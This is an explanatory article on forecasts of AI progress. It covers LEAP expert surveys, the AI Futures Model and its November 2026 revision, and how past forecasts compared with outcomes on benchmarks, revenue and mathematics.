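| 70% | 0% | 33% |

23% is a good estimate of the probability panellists gave to rapid progress if they expected their colleagues to judge the pace almost perfectly. Expecting even a fifth of the panel to call slower progress "rapid" would mean their own probability of rapid progress was tiny.

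It is also unclear whether everyone answered the question as asked. Its full text ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end that the answer should be a share of the panel. One superforecaster later said he had misread it. titotal thinks many others probably gave their own probability of each scenario, in which case the original interpretation would be right for their answers. The published average mixes the two kinds of answer in unknown proportions.

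### The institute's defence

The institute asked about the panel's verdict because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a panel vote provides an agreed answer for scoring the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys, also argued that the method separates a person's own views from those of the group. A panellist who would call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what everyone else will say.

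titotal accepts that some questions need a scorable answer, but replies that a single number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel to recognise it. It could also come from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then adding one or two questions about the panel that the institute can score later.

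In November 2025 the institute corrected its paper and announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's findings, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main ones. That is fair to the report as a whole, which is mostly about other questions, but this was the survey's most relevant question for estimating the probability of very fast progress.

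Karger and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% between three scenarios according to how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each one the best match. The answers are probabilities rather than shares of a vote, though they still depend partly on trust in the panel.

This difference could explain part of the gap between the two surveys. If the true probability of rapid progress were 14%, and h and f were 90% and 10%, the expected share would be 21%, close to LEAP's 23%. But under the same assumptions, the economists' 39% for slow progress would become a share of 41%, and LEAP's experts gave 28%. Something else must therefore have contributed, such as the choice of participants. Profession probably doesn't explain the gap, because LEAP's economists forecast much like its other experts, and the AI professionals in the second survey answered much like the economists.

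### Slow progress is still progress

The slow scenario in Murphy and colleagues' paper includes more progress than a plateau would, although the paper's first release described it as a "plateau at close-to-current levels". By 2030, AI could write a three-minute song as good as a major record label's, plan and book a week's family holiday, and resolve most customer complaints. Household robots would make coffee, though more slowly than people and with occasional help.

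Panellists had no option for zero progress, so the slow scenario's 28% covers everything from a complete halt to fairly steady improvement. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that setting such an ambitious minimum could also have influenced the answers by suggesting that at least this much progress was normal.

One of the report's authors replied that panellists could understand "best match", and that the institute had not designed this question to measure extreme outcomes. He added that some panellists held the opposite view and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. If so, experts who agreed about the future might have chosen different scenarios because they disagreed about what AI could already do.

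Progress since then has made the slow scenario an even worse description of a plateau. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which stopped being true of mathematics in 2026. By November 2026, the best models had time horizons of about forty hours, which also passed the scenario's standard for software, at least on well-specified tasks. If progress had stopped then, a panel in 2030 might still choose "moderate" for software and mathematics, and "slow" only because of robots and everyday work. The 28% should not be read as the chance of a plateau, or even as an upper limit on it.

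Some official scenario sets include a real plateau. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios for 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats all four as plausible but gives no probabilities. In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints", and presented them as aids to planning rather than predictions. Governments can use such scenarios to check whether their plans would work in each case, but because the scenarios have no probabilities attached, their calibration can't be tested against what happens.

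### What changed in later surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, to find out what forecasters thought of the feedback loop in AI research. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of related quantities, but no probability that the loop will take off.

The median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The median expert also expected the world's very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year, although the total includes data centres for ordinary computing as well as AI.

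Panellists sometimes gave similar forecasts for opposite reasons. Some saw data centre construction and the high valuations of AI companies as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without many more staff. A bubble could burst and slow progress, so the two groups may disagree about how likely a plateau is even if their central forecasts match.

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Panellists divided their probability between levels of a scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives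 the average level that people who took both surveys expected AI to reach by 2040:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Forecasts did shift between the two surveys, but only slightly. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Among all experts, the chance of AI reaching at least level 9 went from 32% to 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were released in the nine months between the surveys, and they led some other forecasters to change their forecasts much more. The scale measures AI's influence on society, so an expert could expect faster technical progress without changing this forecast much.

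### A slowdown hidden in the time horizons

Two other questions in the eighth wave say more about a plateau. The institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. It also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. Together, the median answers imply a rate of growth after 2026. The last column assumes that the horizon reaches eight hours in the middle of the forecast year:

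| Group | End of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | About 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 15 months |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 | About 7 years |

The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months for the rest of 2026, then growth nearly five times slower. By comparison, the formula from Whitfill and colleagues gave a doubling time of 21 months if spending on chips stopped rising. On this measure, the experts' central forecast was a plateau, although their average answer for the slow scenario was only 28%.

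The experts may not have intended this, since they answered the questions separately and few people check that two such answers are consistent. Some may also have expected METR to run out of tasks long enough to measure an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed, so most experts probably answered without knowing that the best model was already close to their forecast for the end of the year.

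### Distant dates for AGI

In the same survey, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. A system could cost up to five times as much as a person and still count. The median estimate was 80% in both groups. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected a date of 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. The median date among superforecasters was 2047.

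Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. TED-AI is a harder standard than AGI, so definitions can't explain the gap, but Lifland and colleagues had six more months of evidence. The panel's dates are 21 and 24 years away, which fits what Sarma and colleagues describe as a long-standing habit of predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years.

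The Forecasting Research Institute also asked in the eighth wave when the rapid scenario would arrive, but its summary doesn't include the answers. In the next two waves, it mostly used the scenarios as assumptions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits. In the survey on benefits, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the median expert predicted growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but the published summary has no new estimate of how likely rapid progress is. The figures of 23% and 28% therefore date from before the mathematical results of 2026 and most of the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic.

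### Would automated research triple the pace?

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast, and how their answers would change if AI matched top researchers at various tasks by 2027.

They measured progress by effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. For the answer to be yes, effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

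The deadline makes this a demanding test. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 to 2028, so an acceleration that begins after the start of 2027 has to be larger to compensate. If progress stayed at its old pace throughout 2027, it would have to be five times as fast in 2028. A lasting threefold acceleration that began in 2028 would therefore not count.

The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought its most likely source was better methods for the later stages of training, and that a similar acceleration in the supply of computation was unlikely.

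The experts and superforecasters moved closer together when METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Their medians were then 20.5% and 18%, respectively. METR concludes that this evidence alone would settle most of their disagreement.

A rough calculation shows what they may have disagreed about. Suppose that a threefold acceleration is impossible unless AI can do such projects. Then

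chance of acceleration = chance that AI can do the projects × chance of acceleration if it can

The superforecasters' medians imply a 44% chance that AI could do the projects (8% / 18%), and the experts' imply 98% (20% / 20.5%). On this reading, the two groups roughly agreed about what such AI would lead to but disagreed about whether it would arrive in time. However, medians from such small groups can shift a lot if one person changes an answer. METR calls some of the results fragile because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. It also notes that the experts were not typical of AI specialists, since it chose them for experience in either AI research or forecasting AI progress.

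Success on shorter tasks hardly changed anyone's forecast. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, seemed uninformative because many participants already expected AI to surpass people on it by 2027. One wrote that RE-Bench doesn't capture novelty and open-ended planning well, though both matter a great deal for speeding up research. Another thought developers might improve their scores by training for the test, without making models much better at research in general.

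Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split. When METR asked both groups to suppose that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

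## How do forecasting models put a number on very fast progress?

The LEAP experts' separate answers about time horizons implied a slowdown they may not have intended. A forecasting model avoids this problem because all its dates come from one set of assumptions. It also shows how likely very fast progress is under those assumptions. The AI Futures Model is a detailed public example. The group behind *AI 2027* released it in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since.

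### From computing power to automated research

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes three stages, the first of which ends with an automated coder, as defined earlier. The forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons and choose the horizon an automated coder would need. The model converts that horizon into a required amount of effective compute, so the predicted date for the automated coder depends on how fast chips and software improve.

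AI that can do only part of the coding already speeds up research, which brings the milestone closer. In the model, the scarcity of chips for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas limit this effect.

The second stage depends on research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human researcher's. A company with a SAR would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. In the third stage AI does all the research, and the forecasters use the model to estimate how long it takes to reach TED-AI and superintelligence.

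Only some of the inputs come from data, and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses. So, like Tadepalli, they run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run gives one possible future. If 4% of the runs produce a SAR by a certain date, the model's probability of a SAR by then is 4%.

### Which inputs make the tails fatter

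The chance of very early dates depends strongly on the horizon needed to automate coding and on whether horizon growth steepens over time. The forecasters favour a steepening trend because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. They are much less sure what horizon an automated coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the forecasters, asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

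A simple calculation shows how the two inputs interact. It starts from METR's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and leaves out every other part of the model:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | September 2029 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1 year | October 2031 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
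| 3 years | September 2032 | December 2029 | August 2028 |
| 100 years | September 2035 | September 2031 | January 2029 |

If time horizons double every four months, raising the required horizon from a month to a century delays automated coding by more than three years. On the steepening trend, it adds only 14 months, because each doubling is faster than the last and infinitely many fit into 40 months. A steepening trend therefore gives early dates even when the required horizon is very long. In Kokotajlo's December version of the model, replacing the steepening trend with a steady one delayed automated coding by five years, to 2034. With horizons doubling every four months, as they had recently, the steady trend gave 2030 instead.

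The later stages can also produce very fast runs. With the inputs of Eli Lifland, another author, 38% of simulations contained a loop in which better research taste alone made each doubling of AI's research speed-up come sooner than the last. In the median run, with better taste alone, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

The authors also assume that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research taste, which makes extreme results more common than if each input varied independently. The loop was at least as strong as in the median case of the older *AI 2027* model in 17% of all runs, and in about 35% of the runs that reached an advanced coding milestone in 2027.

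Late dates become more likely if chips, investment or staff grow more slowly, or if new ideas get harder to find at a faster rate. Lifland also adjusts the output by hand for things the model leaves out, such as a shortage of training data or mistakes nobody has found. In December, these adjustments moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these overall forecasts for an automated coder in August:

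| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' early dates are within five months of each other, while their late dates are up to forty years apart. They largely agreed that coding might be automated very soon, but disagreed about how long it could take otherwise.

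### How the dates moved before November

Changes to the model have sometimes mattered more than new evidence. In December 2025, the group replaced the *AI 2027* model. With Lifland's median inputs, this moved the date for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to an automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from giving early automation a smaller effect. In the old model, a lasting doubling of research speed permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency, as if ideas never became harder to find. A bug also exaggerated the speed-up from early AI. New estimates of the inputs, slower growth in chips and staff, and a limit on computation for experiments added about a year each.

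In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. It shortened its estimate of the current doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At a steady four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months, so perhaps a third of the change came from his judgement about what automation requires rather than from faster measured progress.

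In August the group added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The authors prefer the other, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

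Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter:

| Estimates | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | May 2028 |
| Requirement of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
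| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |

The requirement has only a small effect, which is an advantage over time horizons. But today's uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

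Self-reports also depend on the question asked. In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. As a rough test, the same formula can be applied to these estimates, although value is not the same as coding uplift. The multiple would reach 20 in August 2028 if the gains kept growing at their past rate, or in mid-2033 at the slower rate that participants expected.

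The three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which he had chosen before seeing the results. This was mildly reassuring, although his general sense of the pace of progress could have influenced all three sets of guesses. The group's medians moved only about half a year earlier. The group also added the time needed to train a new model before it can use better algorithms, which made the very fastest runs less likely.

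### The November surprise

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. METR put the overall pace at 1.9 times the historical level and attributed 80% of the increase to AI, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

Less than three months earlier, a figure that high by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog after the December release, one of the authors had looked forward to this kind of test, in which the group could compare real-world data on early speed-ups with the model's predictions.

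The authors responded by keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, without changing the model or its input ranges. The median date for a SAR in these simulations was February 2027.

The filter favours runs in which AI was already good at research. In the median run that passed the filter, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026, so it needed little further improvement to match the best human researcher. Progress in these runs also kept accelerating as AI took over more of the work.

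Adding a second condition, an AI speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, made the SAR date later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most of the runs that met the first condition were rising even faster.

Three invented runs show why. All of them reach 1.7 in November, and the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially:

| AI speed-up in May 2026 | In November 2026 | Doubling time of the excess over 1 | Speed-up reaches 5 times |
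|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | July 2027 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 months | May 2028 |

All three runs pass the November filter, but only the middle one also passes the May filter. If most of the runs that pass the November filter look like the top row, the May filter removes them and the median becomes later. The median would become earlier if most looked like the bottom row instead.

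### Simpler routes to a SAR date

Lifland and colleagues also made several forecasts without the full model:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
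| Extend the growth in the extra speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if a software intelligence explosion occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7 times in November | February 2027 |

The straight-line forecast for research taste is the most useful check on the filtered model. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation, and still gives a date in 2027. METR's estimate that the pace has roughly doubled is therefore enough to make the forecast much earlier, even without a feedback loop. The filtered forecast is another five to seven months earlier because it assumes that AI is more capable today and that progress will accelerate further.

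The ECI method gives two dates, depending on the assumptions made about the past. If staff reports of the speed-up are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI had automated almost nothing a year earlier, the whole speed-up must have happened since then, which implies faster growth and moves the date to July.

The six methods are not independent evidence, because several use data from Anthropic and their authors chose them after reading METR's report. The forecast based on staff reports is the latest, but it could be wrong in either direction. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, while an exponential curve may be too low if the speed-up rises more steeply near full automation.

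In their overall forecasts, all the authors thought a SAR would likely arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development considerably. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Their 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 comes from the same set of forecasts.

### How far can one estimate move a forecast?

METR's heavily redacted report strongly influenced these forecasts. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports the AI Futures Project's own warning that the 80% share and the 1.7 figure have much less public evidence behind them than the 1.9-fold rise, which is supported by a published curve.

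The AI-attributable figure of 1.7 is sensitive to both of METR's estimates. If AI caused only 40% of the acceleration, the figure would be about 1.4. If the overall pace had risen to only 1.4 times its earlier level, as in METR's comparison with models from all developers, the figure would be about 1.3 even with an 80% share. Either result would be much less surprising than 1.7.

Filtering on a single figure ignores this uncertainty. A fuller calculation would give more weight to runs near 1.7 without discarding the rest. Someone who had really believed there was a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 would start at odds of 1 to 24. If METR's findings were five times as likely with such a speed-up as without one, the probability would rise only to 17% under Bayes' rule. The findings would have to be 24 times as likely for it to reach 50%.

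The forecasters can reply that the 4% came from a model they never fully trusted, so it should constrain their forecast less. But the same doubt applies to the February 2027 median, which comes from a small, extreme group of that model's runs.

The surprise could also mean that the model's structure is wrong. When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, they reduced the effect of early automation, which added two years to the coding forecast. Less than a year later, METR's report suggested that early automation was having a much larger effect than the new model predicted. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the inputs and the structure, but their preliminary analysis reached no strong conclusion. If the structure is wrong, the surviving runs could still be wrong about what happens next, even though they match one observation.

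Those runs can be tested against today's AI, because most of them require AI to have research taste at or near the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. In August, Halstead cited unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. But METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. A median researcher may not make such contributions either, so the two findings are compatible, but together they only weakly support a SAR within three months.

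### The critics and the simpler model

Criticism of the group's models began well before the November forecast. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, criticized the original version in 2025. Lifland revised that model in June, and titotal accepted that the revision addressed some objections but thought most still stood. One defender of the project replied that the formal model was mainly a sanity check and that almost nobody involved had based their beliefs on it.

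That defence is harder to apply to the newer model, because the model's errors could directly affect Kokotajlo's forecast. He wrote in December that his intuition favoured earlier dates than the model did, but that he had moved his forecast later and was mostly following the model. By November, the earlier dates looked better than his revised forecast.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) used a much smaller model to test the AI Futures Model's conclusions and found them fairly robust to simplification. This addresses another possible objection, that the AI Futures Model has too many parts for anyone to check. The predicted date in METR's model depended most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly AI takes over research tasks. The other inputs had modest effects.

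METR's result suggests that complexity is not the main problem, but a simple model and a complex one can share mistaken inputs. METR named two major uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can do. Anthropic's redacted estimates might have reduced the first uncertainty.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He also asks whether forecasters should rely so heavily on the exact points on Anthropic's capability graph, because small differences in an exponential's growth rate can produce very different dates. In the three invented runs above, a difference of 0.3 in the speed-up for May moved the date of a fivefold speed-up by 13 months.

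All of the group's recent dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their dates would no longer apply if companies or governments followed that advice.

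## How well have forecasts of AI progress matched what happened?

The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI speed-up that METR's figures implied for November 2026. Since 2021, AI has also beaten the median forecast on most of the questions in the best-known contests and surveys. But forecasters have overestimated progress on some benchmarks, and company leaders have often expected milestones too early.

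### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reports the first results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
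|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far above what the forecasters thought likely. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected AI to score above 50% on MATH by 2025, but AI reached that level three years earlier.

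The timing exaggerated the error, because the 50.3% score, from Google's Minerva model, came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was only about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit, and they gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

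Forecasts made after that surprise did better. In June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast from the previous summer, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). Metaculus forecasters did about as well, while Hypermind's missed MMLU badly again.

Steinhardt also compared AI experts with superforecasters, using a separate tournament with questions about 2024. The answers weren't known yet, so he compared both groups' forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. The superforecasters' predictions implied a 5% chance of a score above their 95th percentile, but Metaculus forecasters put that chance at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. They put the chance of a score above the AI experts' 95th percentile at 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. Both groups probably underestimated the scores and were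 overconfident, the superforecasters more so than the AI experts.

An analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy likewise found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark progress. But some older forecasts held up better. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their predictions with events about six years later and finds them "just right" overall.

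### Forecasts for 2025

The most balanced record comes from a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI reviewed with the survey's organisers. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast progress.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
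|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (strong human solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
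| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, and underestimated revenue and scores on OSWorld and Cybench. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because these would draw attention to their models' hacking skills.

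The accurate median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it depended on people who answered the survey after OpenAI announced o3's score of 24%. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), and the announcement came during that period. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

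Part of the revenue error came from an old starting figure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure and removed 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

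Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that they were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue. Cotra notes that this is the opposite of the common belief that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

### Todd's scoring of eighteen months

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He estimated that someone would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

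| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

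Todd expected faster AI progress than most of the LEAP panel, which he had joined in August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, scored 25% on FrontierMath, so his forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 implied very little further progress. Some of the later rise in scores came from Epoch AI's corrections to the test, which affected 42% of the problems. But even if every corrected problem had previously been impossible to get right, a score of 94% on the new version would equal about 55% on the old one.

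His other forecasts were better. In total, three results fell within his intervals, and for the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If AI passes a December forecast by October, we already know the forecast was too low, but we usually have to wait until December to know that a forecast was too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he acknowledges it may be too optimistic.

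LEAP's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon failed even sooner. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR's result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was already within that range on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thinks that forecast is on track.

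Some apparent failures to predict AI progress came from not knowing how capable AI already was. The panel's starting figure of 1.5 hours was the best published result, but Todd dates the 3-hour horizon to April, so the panel's figure may already have been out of date. The outdated revenue figure and the FrontierMath forecasts made just before o3 had a similar problem.

### Famous problems in mathematics

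Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The survey is part of a series that began in 2016, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes its methods.

LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

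AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and, working with Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among several long-standing problems solved with substantial help from AI.

A median forecast that was 28 years too late doesn't show how much chance the researchers gave to an early date. If the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would mean about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. LEAP's 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year. One event at such odds could be bad luck, but luck is much less likely to explain both the 32 resolved problems in djbinder's top 100 and two Millennium problems resolved within three months.

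Todd says he was wrong because he had not expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing truly new insights.

### How close was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a very fast path to superintelligence stage by stage, with figures and dates. Its authors grade it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 75% means that real events took sixteen months to get as far as the scenario did in twelve.

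AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. SWE-bench scores were far behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion. The overall result depended on the averaging method, because seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gave 75%, but the authors preferred to average the categories.

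In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of this increase may have come about because they stopped grading the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had been much too fast. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. They also wrote that China did not seem to have merged its AI projects as the scenario had predicted.

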